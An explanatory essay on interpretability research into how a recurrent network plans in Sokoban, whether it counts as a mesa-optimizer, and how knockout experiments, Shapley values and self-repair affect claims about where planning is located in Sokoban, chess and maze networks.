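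The network uses separate short-term and long-term channels to distinguish between visits to the same square, such as when one box will go right across it and a second box will later go down across it. A single channel per direction could not do this. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the channels' accuracy by AUC, the chance that a channel is more active on a square where the move in question will happen than on one where it won't. Short-term channels score above 95% for box movements in the next ten steps. Long-term channels are better for later movements, and together the two types predict movements up to 50 steps ahead.

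In the example, a long-term channel holds the second box's downward move in advance, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square. Once the first box has moved, the activation for "right" disappears and the suppression ends. The value in the long-term channel can then pass into the short-term "down" channel, so the moves happen in the correct order without the network having to count steps.

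### From a route to the next action

The network must convert a box's route into agent movements before the agent can act on it. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down. One of the agent-down channels therefore copies a box-down channel and shifts the copy up by one square. The agent-movement channels also build paths from the agent to the box it will push.

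Four more channels, one per direction, which Taufeeque and colleagues call grid-next-action channels, pick out the immediate move. They combine the agent's planned movements with a signal that marks its current square. Each planned direction suppresses the other three, which leaves one direction active on that square. Another four channels each take the highest value from one of these grids and spread it over the whole board, and the final part of the network uses them to choose the action.

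After the agent moves, the network receives the new board. Weights that detect the new positions of the agent and boxes then remove the completed step from the stored route, so the route gets shorter as the agent follows it.

### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the planning process with a level in which a box has two equally good routes to its target. Imagine an open floor where the target is two rows below the box and two columns to its right. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. (Routes with more turns are just as short, but the network favours straight lines.)

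Planning begins in the encoder, the first part of the network to process the image. Its weights detect boxes and targets a few squares away. They activate the box-down channel below the box and above the target, and the box-right channel to the right of the box and to the left of the target. This creates four pieces of route, two leaving the box and two arriving at the target.

The pieces then grow through convolution. Let *A<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) be the activation of channel *m* on square *x*. The input that channel *k* receives on that square includes

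Σ<sub>*m*</sub> Σ<sub>*δ*</sub> *W<sub>k,m</sub>*(*δ*) *A<sub>m</sub>*(*x* + *δ*),

where *δ* covers the square itself and its eight neighbours. The weights *W<sub>k,m</sub>* that connect one channel to another form a small grid called a kernel.

If the kernel that connects the box-right channel to itself has a positive weight for the left-hand neighbour, activity on one square spreads to the square on its right, which extends the route forwards from the box. A positive weight for the right-hand neighbour spreads activity to the left, which extends the route backwards from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan-extension kernels. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, so a route arriving from the left can turn down. These turn kernels have smaller weights, so the network continues in a straight line where it can.

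In the example, the piece that goes down from the box grows until it is level with the target. The piece that leads right into the target grows backwards to the same corner, and the two join. The other two pieces join at the opposite corner. Bidirectional search works this way too, extending paths from both the start and the goal until they meet. Bush and colleagues had already noticed that the arrows in their network resembled a parallel version of it, and the kernels show how such arrows could form.

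The extension kernels alone would continue a route past the target or through a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values at the target and wall squares.

The network still has to choose between the two complete routes, because "down" and "right" are both active on the box's square and the agent can push only one way. The kernels between the short-term channels for different directions mostly have negative weights, so each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In their example level, "down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right", which breaks the tie by the sixth tick. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so they can keep a route for later use.

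### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the rules are much simpler than the network's. Consider the box-right channel along a corridor of four squares, with a box on square 1. At each update, squares 2 and 3 take the average of their two neighbours:

*R*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) = ½ *R*(*x* − 1) + ½ *R*(*x* + 1).

One half of the sum extends the route forwards, and the other half extends it backwards. The box keeps square 1 at +1. In one version of the corridor, square 4 is the end of a segment that leads to the target, and it also stays at +1. In the other version, square 4 is a wall, and its value is 0 until the route reaches square 3 and −1 after that.

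| Update | Target: square 2 | Target: square 3 | Wall: square 2 | Wall: square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Eventually | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The route to the target fills in from both ends and becomes strong along its whole length. The route to the wall grows at first, but then the negative value spreads back from the wall, removing square 3 from the route and weakening square 2.

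Now suppose that "down" and "right" compete on the box's square, and both start at 0.6. Each update reinforces a direction and subtracts half of its rival:

*D*<sub>new</sub> = 1.6*D* − 0.5*R*,

*R*<sub>new</sub> = 1.5*R* − 0.5*D*,

with both values kept between 0 and 1. Over five updates, *D* goes through 0.66, 0.76, 0.92, 1 and 1, while *R* goes through 0.60, 0.57, 0.48, 0.25 and 0. A small difference in self-reinforcement is enough to decide between two equal routes. If a wall has already reduced *R* to 0.33, it reaches zero after only two updates. Without the subtracted terms, both directions rise to 1 and neither wins.

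The real weights show this structure most clearly when averaged over many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues plot the individual kernels that connect the box-down channels to each other, and most don't match the ideal pattern. Their diagram of the algorithm therefore summarizes what many irregular kernels do together.

### Backing out of a dead end

To study pruning in the real network, Taufeeque and colleagues built a 20×20 level in which the first route the network tries is a dead end. The route grows backwards from the target to a junction, where it continues straight rather than turning because the weights for straight extension are larger. It then hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall.

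At the second wall, the activation becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels pass this negative value back along the route, just as they pass on positive values. This weakens the direction that had dominated at the junction, and the other direction replaces it. The new piece of route then joins the piece growing from the box.

The network's equations suggest why the negative value appears only when a route arrives. The activation that other squares receive is

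*h* = *o* × tanh(*c*),

where *c* is the cell state and *o* is a gate that can be negative in this network. On the wall, *o* is negative. While *c* is close to zero, *h* is too. If an arriving route makes *c* positive, *h* becomes negative.

To test the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative values around the second wall with positive ones of the same size. The network did not back out, and its route went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels.

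This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the long-term channels. In the short-term channels, many of the falls must have other causes. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative values there also come from competition between directions and from heuristics that avoid unsolvable positions. Because they selected events that already looked like pruning, the percentages don't show how often the network escapes from a bad route. The test also measured only activations, so it doesn't show whether the agent went on to solve the level.

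### Editing channels and probes

If a channel stores a planned direction, changing its values should change what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 game steps and compared the results with edits based on the probes from their earlier study of this network. An edit counted as a success if it could make the agent take any of the alternative actions they tried.

| What they edited | Success rate |
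|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |

For box movement, the margins of error overlap, so the channels are at best slightly better than the probe. Even so, channels labeled by inspection work about as well as directions found by training. The channels also have the advantage that each has its own kernels, which researchers can examine to find out where its values come from.

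The channels have a much clearer advantage for the agent's movements. Their success rate there is low partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one. The high rate for the grid-next-action channels is weak evidence of planning, because those channels are so close to the output.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network's weights, rather than its activations. In the level with two equally good routes, they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, whereas the unedited network quickly dropped one. This confirms that these kernels cause the network to drop one route in that level, but one constructed level isn't enough to tell how well the mechanism works in ordinary play.

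### Making routes reach further

Taufeeque and colleagues also used the explanation to extend the network's range. In large levels, a route fades after about 10 to 15 squares, before its two ends can meet. This would explain why the network fails on the larger zig-zag levels.

If each square passes on 80% of the signal it receives, about 1% is left after 20 squares. If the weights are 1.2 times as large, each square passes on 96%, and 44% is left after 20 squares. A modest change in the weights can therefore greatly change how far a route reaches.

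When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that carry activations between layers and ticks by 1.2, the network could solve the 16×16 zig-zag level and similar levels up to 25×25. Scaling the weights also let it solve a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. The paper's main text gives the factor for this level as 1.4, but an appendix gives it as 1.2 and includes a figure in which the agent gets stuck in a loop with 1.4.

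Whichever factor is right, the result is good evidence that fading signals were what limited the network in these levels. However, these levels were chosen for their length, so success on them doesn't show that scaling helps with puzzles that are hard because the boxes block each other.

### The same design from other starting points

A network could arrive at an unusual solution by chance, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random weights. They found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original when counted the same way. The average kernels in all four extend routes both forwards and backwards. Most also have the winner-takes-all pattern, in which a direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others.

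The design therefore seems to be a common result of training this architecture on Sokoban, and the architecture probably encourages it. Bush and colleagues point out that what happens on a Sokoban square depends on its immediate neighbours, which suits convolutions. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn something quite different.

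### How closely it resembles a search program

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the network with four components that search algorithms have in common.

| Component | Ordinary search program | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete positions | Directions stored on each square, with each box handled separately |
| Transition model | Rules that give the position after each move | Kernels that extend a route by one square, with negative values at obstacles |
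| Heuristic for exploring | A ranking of which options to try | A preference for straight lines, and a pull towards nearby boxes and targets |
| Value | A score for a plan or its final position | The strength of activation along a route |

The claim about a transition model is correct in a limited sense. The kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values encode that walls block it. But the kernels only indicate where a route could continue. They don't produce the board that would result from the push, whereas a chess program's transition model produces the whole future position, so the program can check anything about it.

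Many Sokoban plans fail for reasons that aren't visible along the box's path. In Bush and colleagues' example of a revised plan, the corridor was open, but the agent could not get behind the box to push it out at the end. The extension kernels alone would allow that route, so some other part of the network has to account for where the agent can stand. The wording in the conference version's abstract, that the kernels represent *part* of a learned transition model, is therefore more accurate than the 2025 title's "a transition model and value function".

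The comparison with a value function is looser. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The activations along a route reflect how promising it is, since a connection to a target strengthens them and a wall weakens them, and they influence which route the network chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a route's value emerges as the activations settle, whereas a conventional program calculates a score and stores it. On this account, the same numbers represent both the route and its value, which may be why the earlier study found no separate values.

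But this value leaves out the cost of each step, which the training reward includes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. The completed route then becomes stronger and suppresses the other routes.

Researchers tested whether the network compares the lengths of routes, using a level with a short route and a long one. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing before the target, so that the long route no longer needed more time to finish. The network completed both and chose the long one, which reached the target with the higher activation. If it had been comparing lengths, it should have chosen the short one.

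This result is still consistent with search, because breadth-first search could make the same mistake if someone gave a long route a head start. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, explores every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. It finds a shortest route because it reaches the goal along that route first, without scoring routes by length. The experiment does show that the network's preference for short routes depends on how its kernels spread activity, not on an objective that penalises length.

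### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The research organisation FAR AI, where Taufeeque and colleagues work, called this network a mesa-optimizer before anyone had explained its algorithm. *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 forum post, based the claim on behaviour such as the network's improvement with extra thinking time. A reader asked how the researchers knew that the network used this time for search, rather than to compute more complex features of the current board, as an ordinary network with more layers might. The reader added that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search.

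The kernels are much better evidence on this question than the behaviour was. During the extra ticks, the network extends routes, prunes some, and settles conflicts between directions. The routes are complex features of the current board, but they describe possible future movements, and obstacles further along a route change what happens at its start. Taufeeque and colleagues say their paper settles whether an agent can be a mesa-optimizer, with this network as the example.

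The strongest reason to doubt that the network plans is that each step follows a local rule. A square becomes active if its neighbour is active, turns negative if there is a wall, and suppresses one direction if another is stronger. None of these rules operates on a complete plan. Dead-end filling, a maze-solving algorithm, finds a route in much the same way.

The similarity is no coincidence, because the research that led to the Sokoban work included an early maze experiment, reported in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. Its author trained a convolutional network on 9×9 mazes, then ran it on a 33×33 maze and watched the output change. Positive values seemed to spread from the start and goal, and negative values from the dead ends. At a junction, the filling appeared to pause until all but one of the branches had filled. The author calls the network "technically a learned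 optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow to teach much about more capable systems. The evidence for this algorithm is much weaker than the evidence on Sokoban, since it consists of a series of images from one maze.

The Sokoban network goes beyond dead-end filling, which would keep both routes when two are open. In the network, competition between directions removes one of them, and the remaining route may not be the shortest.

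The network could also be searching even though each step is local. A computer carries out tree search through simple operations on small pieces of data, and no single operation processes a complete plan. The objection is stronger when applied to what the operations achieve together. In the Sokoban network, they find a path for a box and can abandon one that is blocked. The need to coordinate several boxes makes Sokoban much harder than a maze, and researchers have a less complete explanation of how the network does this.

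Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first to save steps, but they don't explain when or why it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is best. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they suspect that some of these hold heuristics that matter in harder levels. The unexplained parts could contain a more sophisticated comparison of plans or a collection of rules for common situations.

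### What depends on the definition of search

If search means generating and comparing more than one line of play, the network searches in the level with two equal routes. It represents both routes at once, and the stronger one suppresses the other. This is a good reason to revise the earlier study's tentative conclusion that the network doesn't search, at least for alternative paths of a single box. The network compares directions on individual squares, so it can choose between routes without giving either a total score.

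In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network fits this definition less well, because two routes are not many and nobody has measured how many complete alternatives it usually considers. Its criterion is activation strength, which tends to favour routes that connect early and in straight lines. The slides describe this criterion as "sort of a value function" and still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

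Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicit objective. The Sokoban network arguably represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets explicitly, since it has channels that mark targets and grows routes backwards from them. But the preference for targets is also built into the kernels that start, extend and stop routes, so there may be no separate objective that researchers could replace without changing the rest of the planner.

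Researchers could test how general the planning process is by removing the marks for the real targets, marking other squares as targets instead, and checking whether the network builds complete routes to them, prunes the blocked ones and pushes the boxes there. Success would show that the process works with whatever destinations the target channels contain, but not whether it could serve a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from certain squares. A general search program could do that with a new scoring rule, but a network whose kernels only build routes towards targets probably could not.

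## What knockouts show about where planning is located

Researchers understand the Sokoban network's weights well enough to describe how it extends its routes. For the chess and maze networks, the evidence about where planning happens comes mostly from removing or overwriting parts and measuring how much worse the network performs. These experiments can mislead, since removing a part that computes plans may change nothing, and removing a part that computes nothing about the future may severely hurt performance.

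### Four claims about a component

A researcher who says that a network plans in a certain channel or attention head could mean any of four things.

| Claim about the component | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about future moves | A probe on its activations | Whether the network uses the information |
| It is necessary for good play | Ablation | What it contributes |
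| It is sufficient to redirect behaviour | Steering, or patching in activations from another input | How the network normally sets its value |
| It performs the planning computation | Comparing its inputs with its outputs, and reading its weights | Whether other components do the same work |

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested both whether language models carry information about a coming rhyme and whether that information affects what they write. The models were given the first line of a rhyming couplet and wrote the second. In the largest models of three families, probes on the activations at the line break could often predict the rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions took the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models carried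 the information at the line break but didn't use it there, relying instead on the last word of the first line.

In the maze network, a component can redirect behaviour without being necessary. Editing one activation in channel 55 can send the mouse to a new place, but deleting the whole channel only slightly weakens the cheese's influence on where the mouse goes.

The Sokoban network's four "pooled next-action" channels do no planning. They come just before the output and only pass on a move that other channels have already picked out. Yet *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that edits to them changed the agent's action as intended 99.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the channels that store the boxes' routes. Success at redirecting behaviour is therefore not a measure of how much a component plans.

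### Two copies and a relay

The difference between being necessary and doing the work is easiest to see in a made-up network. Suppose components A and B each compute the same plan, and either is enough to solve a level. Write *v*(*S*) for the solve rate when only the components in the set *S* are working:

*v*(none) = 0, *v*(A) = *v*(B) = *v*(A, B) = 1.

When two components can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both causes complete failure. A researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

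The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoids this mistake. A component's Shapley value is the improvement it makes when it is added, averaged over every order in which the components can be added one by one. Here, A raises the solve rate from 0 to 1 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½. The same is true of B.

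Shapley values alone can't distinguish two spare copies from two components that are both necessary. If A and B are copies, each receives ½. If each does half of the calculation and the network needs both, whichever joins second gets the credit, so each still receives ½ on average. Removing one component does no harm in the first case but makes the calculation fail in the second. Researchers therefore need the results of removing the components separately as well as together.

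Now add a relay, R, which passes the finished plan to the output and computes no part of it. The network succeeds if R works and at least one of A and B does. There are six orders in which the three components can join:

| Order of joining | Component that brings success |
|---|---|
| R, A, B | A |
| R, B, A | B |
| A, R, B | R |
| B, R, A | R |
| A, B, R | R |
| B, A, R | R |

The relay gets ⅔ of the credit and each planner gets ⅙. Removing one component at a time is even more misleading, because removing the relay destroys performance while removing either planner alone does no harm. Both methods correctly measure how much the outcome depends on each component, but not what the component computes.

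### Clearing the Sokoban network's stored plans

One ablation in the Sokoban work tests the 59 path channels, which hold the network's planned routes. For each channel tested, Taufeeque and colleagues set the value stored from earlier to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone. The channel could still hold whatever the network computes in one step from the board and the untouched channels, but it could no longer accumulate information over several steps. They chose this method because setting the channels to zero throughout would have disabled them completely.

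They ran this on levels of medium difficulty and measured how far the solve rate fell compared with the intact network.

| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| All 37 non-path channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 |

The random group controls for the number of channels, since clearing 59 channels would probably do more damage than clearing 37, whatever they contained. When the numbers are equal, clearing path channels still does about four times as much harm.

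The experiment measures how much the network depends on its memory of the plan. Clearing the stored copy would do no harm if the network rebuilt its whole plan at every step, but should almost completely ruin performance if it made the plan once and then followed it. The result lies in between, which makes sense if the network extends its planned routes by a few squares per tick. It can rebuild a short route in one step but not a long one, so the damage should be concentrated in levels with long routes. Sorting the failures by route length would test this.

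The kernels that extend, prune and choose between routes were intact throughout, so the fall in the solve rate doesn't show where the network constructs its plans. Clearing the path channels would do the same kind of damage if they only stored routes that another part of the network had worked out. The argument that these channels help construct the plans depends on the kernels that connect them.

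The small effect of the non-path channels should also be interpreted with care, because this test detects only whether channels matter as memory. The non-path group includes the next-action channels, which carry the chosen move to the output. The network needs these channels to act, but it recomputes them at each step, so clearing their earlier values has little effect.

The random subset also says something about redundancy. Each direction has at least three box-movement channels. If these were interchangeable copies, clearing 37 of the 59 would usually leave a working copy for most directions, and the damage should be slight. Instead, the numbers fit a simple model in which every cleared channel multiplies the solve rate by the same factor. Clearing 59 channels leaves 42.4% of the original rate, so the factor is 0.424<sup>1/59</sup> ≈ 0.986. For 37 channels, this predicts a fall of

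1 − 0.986<sup>37</sup> ≈ 41%,

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Two data points can't establish the model, and an average could hide a few vital channels. But the match suggests that the stored plan is spread over many channels that do partly different jobs, as the division into short-term and long-term channels would also lead one to expect.

A cruder experiment in the same paper replaced the network's entire hidden state with its average value at the first tick of every step, and the network then solved no levels at all. Doing the same to any one of three of the gates that control each update had the same result. This loss of 100% is much less informative than one of 57.6%, because everything the network computes, including planning, perception and movement, passes through these parts.

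The cell state, which an LSTM is designed to use as its long-term memory, mattered much less. Averaging it lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and averaging the gate that controls how much of it the network keeps lowered the rate by only 2.7%. Most of the information from earlier steps flows through the hidden state instead, so the cell state doesn't store most of the plan.

### One connection, most of the channels, or a redundant set

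The main experiments on the three networks seem to show very different degrees of localization.

| Network | Intervention | Share of the network | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Set one attention weight in head L12H12 to zero | 1 of about 1.5 million attention weights | Log odds of the correct move fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | The head's other 4,095 weights together have a much smaller effect |
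| Sokoban | Clear the stored values of the path channels | 59 of 96 channels | Solve rate falls by 57.6% | 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels |
| Maze | Replace the cheese-tracking channels with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | 11 of 128 channels in one layer | Most probable action at the decision square changes in 40% of mazes | 11% when the cheese is in the same place |

The comparison in the last column makes each network's result meaningful. The data don't support ranking the networks by how localized their planning is, with chess extremely localized, Sokoban spread out, and the maze network somewhere in between.

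The sizes of these interventions are measured in different units. An attention weight controls a connection between two squares, and each of Leela's heads passes 32 numbers along that connection, so setting one weight to zero blocks all 32. A Sokoban channel has one number for each of the board's 100 squares, so clearing 59 channels affects 5,900 numbers. The eleven maze channels contain 2,816 numbers. By this count, the chess intervention is still the smallest, but the gap is narrower than a comparison of one part in a million with more than half of a network suggests.

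The measures of damage differ even more. Suppose a level requires 40 correct moves, any mistake is fatal, and mistakes are independent. A network that gets each move right 99.5% of the time solves 82% of levels. If a knockout lowers its accuracy to 98% per move, the log odds of a correct move fall by only 1.4 and the network still gets nearly every move right, but the solve rate drops to 45% because the risk of a mistake accumulates over 40 moves. In a chess puzzle where the correct move starts at 50%, the same fall in log odds would lower it to about 20% and probably change the network's choice. Converting between a solve rate and a log-odds score therefore requires knowing how confident the network was and how many moves it had to get right.

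The test cases also differ. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles selected because a weak network fails them. The Sokoban researchers used whole levels, which mix easy and difficult moves. Mini and colleagues looked at the decision square, where a change in the cheese's apparent location should matter most.

The experiments disrupt different things. The chess experiment cuts a route between two squares, the Sokoban one erases memory, and the maze one gives the network false information about a goal. Although the route found in Leela is narrow, the experiment on its piece-movement heads suggests that the calculation behind it is spread more widely, since that experiment involved up to 29 heads across all 15 layers.

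A fair comparison between networks would have to keep more of the experimental conditions the same. In each network, researchers could remove randomly chosen fractions of the components that carry future moves and record how the choice of a single difficult move changes. If many components carry the same information, the choice would change little until most of them were removed. If the network depends on one small set of components, removal would usually have no effect, but the network would fail abruptly whenever that set was among those removed.

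### Activations the network has never had

A knockout can create a combination of activations that no input would produce and that therefore did not occur in training. The network may then perform worse because the combination is abnormal rather than because it lacks the removed information.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a case where the distortion goes the other way and hides damage. Transformers rescale their activations, dividing them by a factor *S* that depends on their overall size. Removing an attention head usually makes the total smaller, so the factor shrinks to some *S*′ and everything that remains gets amplified. If the correct answer had the score *z* and the head contributed *d* to it, the score changes by about

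Δ = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) *z* − (*S*/*S*′) *d*.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10, removing it lowers the score by only 0.31 when *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. When the ratio is 1.06, the score *rises* by 0.07, so removing a helpful head appears to help. Rushing and Nanda closely examined one head on the words where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 every time when they set the head's output to zero, and about 91% of the time when they replaced it with output from another text. They estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for 30% of what a removed head contributes.

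Leela rescales its running total after every addition, not only at the end, so the same thing could happen at each layer. This is less likely in the Sokoban ablation, because recomputing the cleared channels keeps their values closer to those that occurred in training.

### Repair by later layers

Some networks also compensate more actively. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers disrupt the layer and let the change spread through everything after it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be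 larger, since losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

Later layers can compensate when an earlier one is disrupted. When McGrath and colleagues disrupted one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. The compensation was usually only partial. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

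This model learned backups even though it was trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off components during training. The earlier explanation that networks learn backups because of dropout therefore can't be complete.

Rushing and Nanda found the same effect when they removed single heads and tested models on ordinary text. The effect was incomplete and very irregular, and sometimes it overcompensated. They suggest that it happens partly because several heads can do the same job, and each does it only if no earlier head has, so when one is removed, the next does the job instead. They also found evidence against this idea, including heads with basic functions that seem to have no backup.

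A dormant backup differs from the two copies in the made-up example, which both work all the time. Probing or inspecting activations could reveal both copies, but a dormant backup would show up only after the other component is removed. Shapley values are the same in both cases because they depend only on the results of removal. They give a dormant backup half the credit for work it normally doesn't do. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem of responsibility and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help.

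The evidence for self-repair comes from language models, and its extent in these three networks is unknown. Leela is also a transformer, so the modest effect of ablating L12H12 in most puzzles may understate how much the intact network uses it. A kind of repair is directly visible in Sokoban, where the network usually replaces a poor route once researchers stop writing that route into it. After a brief edit, the rest of a recurrent network has many ticks to recover, which is one reason to repeat the intervention at every step, as the channel ablation does.

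### Components chosen on the test cases

Researchers usually search for a component with a large effect and then report that effect. If they use the same cases to find the component and to measure its effect, some of the measured effect may be luck. If 360 attention heads all had the same true effect, random error alone would put the largest measured effect about three standard deviations above the average.

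This kind of luck is not a serious concern for L12H12, because Jenner and colleagues averaged over more than 22,000 puzzles and removing this head had a far larger effect than removing any other. The selection of puzzles is a greater concern, because which head ranks as most important can depend on the puzzles chosen. Most of these puzzles contain a sacrifice on the first move's square, and later work by Cruz found that other heads, or none, were important in other types of puzzle.

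The maze experiments are more open to question. Mini and colleagues picked their eleven channels by eye and chose the strength of the edit to channel 55 by trying values on a single maze. They also tuned the edits to all eleven channels to make the mouse as easy to redirect as possible. That is a sensible way to find out whether the mouse can be redirected, but it makes the reported success rates somewhat too high as estimates of how strongly the channels influence the mouse.

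### Better tests of location

Replacing a component's activations with those from another input, as the maze researchers did, avoids many of the strange combinations that zeros create, but the replacement contains information of its own. Cheese channels from another maze can give the mouse a false cheese location, so a comparison with replacements from mazes that have the cheese in the same place is needed. Single replacements are also noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each measurement. In transformers, researchers can also hold the rescaling factors at their original values, which removes that source of false repair.

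When components are redundant, intervening on them one at a time can miss a small group that is jointly responsible, so they need to be tested together. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of single attention heads at the line break and found no effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the last word of the first line, and replaced the top few together. With up to three heads, the rhyme hardly ever changed. With five, 46% of the completions took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best layer.

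Those five heads could still have been passing on other differences between the two prompts. To isolate the route, Ma and Rui changed only the activations at the last word, recorded what the five heads output at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise untouched run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the design is a good model for chess experiments. It would show how much of the third move's influence reaches the first move's square through a proposed group of heads.

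Choosing which heads to disable together is difficult because Leela's 360 heads form 64,620 pairs and more than 7.7 million triples. Researchers can choose a group based on a hypothesis, as Ma and Rui did with attention, or at random. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted input, describes disabling random groups of four, six or all eight heads in a layer by making each head attend equally to every position available to it. Random groups can show whether a function survives widespread damage, but they could easily miss a particular pair of heads that back each other up.

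To avoid selection bias, researchers should choose components and edit strengths on one set of cases and report the effects on another. For claims about planning, the second set should also contain a different kind of case. For example, a head chosen on sacrifices should be tested on quiet tactics, and channels chosen on ordinary Sokoban levels should be tested on levels with unusually long routes.

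The most demanding remedy is to test a whole proposed algorithm. Causal scrubbing, the method behind Mini and colleagues' replacements of the cheese channels, starts from a written hypothesis about what each component depends on. When the hypothesis covers the whole algorithm, the method replaces every component's activations at once with others that should work equally well if the hypothesis is right, and scrambles everything that should be irrelevant. If the network still plays well, the hypothesis is enough to explain its performance. A collapse in performance means the hypothesis is missing something important, even if each part looked convincing on its own.

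Of the three accounts, only the Sokoban one is detailed enough for this test. Averaging the cell state was a small step towards it, because it tested a simplified version of the network's update rule. The averaging reduced the network's performance by about a fifth. A full test would replace the irregular kernels with the idealised ones, scramble the 21 channels that nobody has been able to label, and count the levels the network still solves.

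### A planner or a bottleneck

Knockouts can support the claim that search happens in a particular component if they show more than a large drop in performance. Researchers can also probe the activations that enter the component. If the probe can read the finished plan there, the component is passing it on. If those activations contain only the information needed to form the plan, and the plan appears in the component's output, the component may be doing the planning.

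By this standard, L12H12 looks like a bottleneck. The third move's target square matters most in the layers just before this head, and probes can read much of the third move there. The head seems to move the result of earlier layers' work to the square where it affects the current move. That work could be a localized search or the combined output of dozens of piece-movement heads and stored patterns. Cutting the connection would lower the log odds in the same way in either case.

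The check is harder to apply to the Sokoban network. Its path channels feed their own values back into themselves at every tick, so the partly built plan is both their input and their output. The same channels store the plan and build it, and only the weights distinguish the two functions. Together, the knockouts and the kernels support the view that the network builds routes using most of its channels and every square of the board. This is evidence of some kind of planning, but not of a small, separate planning module.

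The pattern of damage also helps to distinguish a component that plans from one that only relays information. Removing a relay should harm easy and difficult decisions alike, because both depend on information passing through it. Removing a planning component should do the most harm where the right move depends on later moves, and leave obvious moves unaffected. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles are all difficult, so they can't provide this comparison. Running the same knockouts on positions with an obvious recapture would provide it, if the network gave the correct moves in both sets similar probabilities before the knockout.

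Even if removing a component hurt play only in difficult positions, that would show look-ahead but not search. To show that search is localized, researchers would need positions with two good continuations, like the ones Cruz collected. They would look for a component whose removal leaves the network able to judge each continuation when it is the only good one, but unable to choose the better one when both are available. Leela may have no such component, because the final step that turns scores into probabilities could be doing all the comparing.
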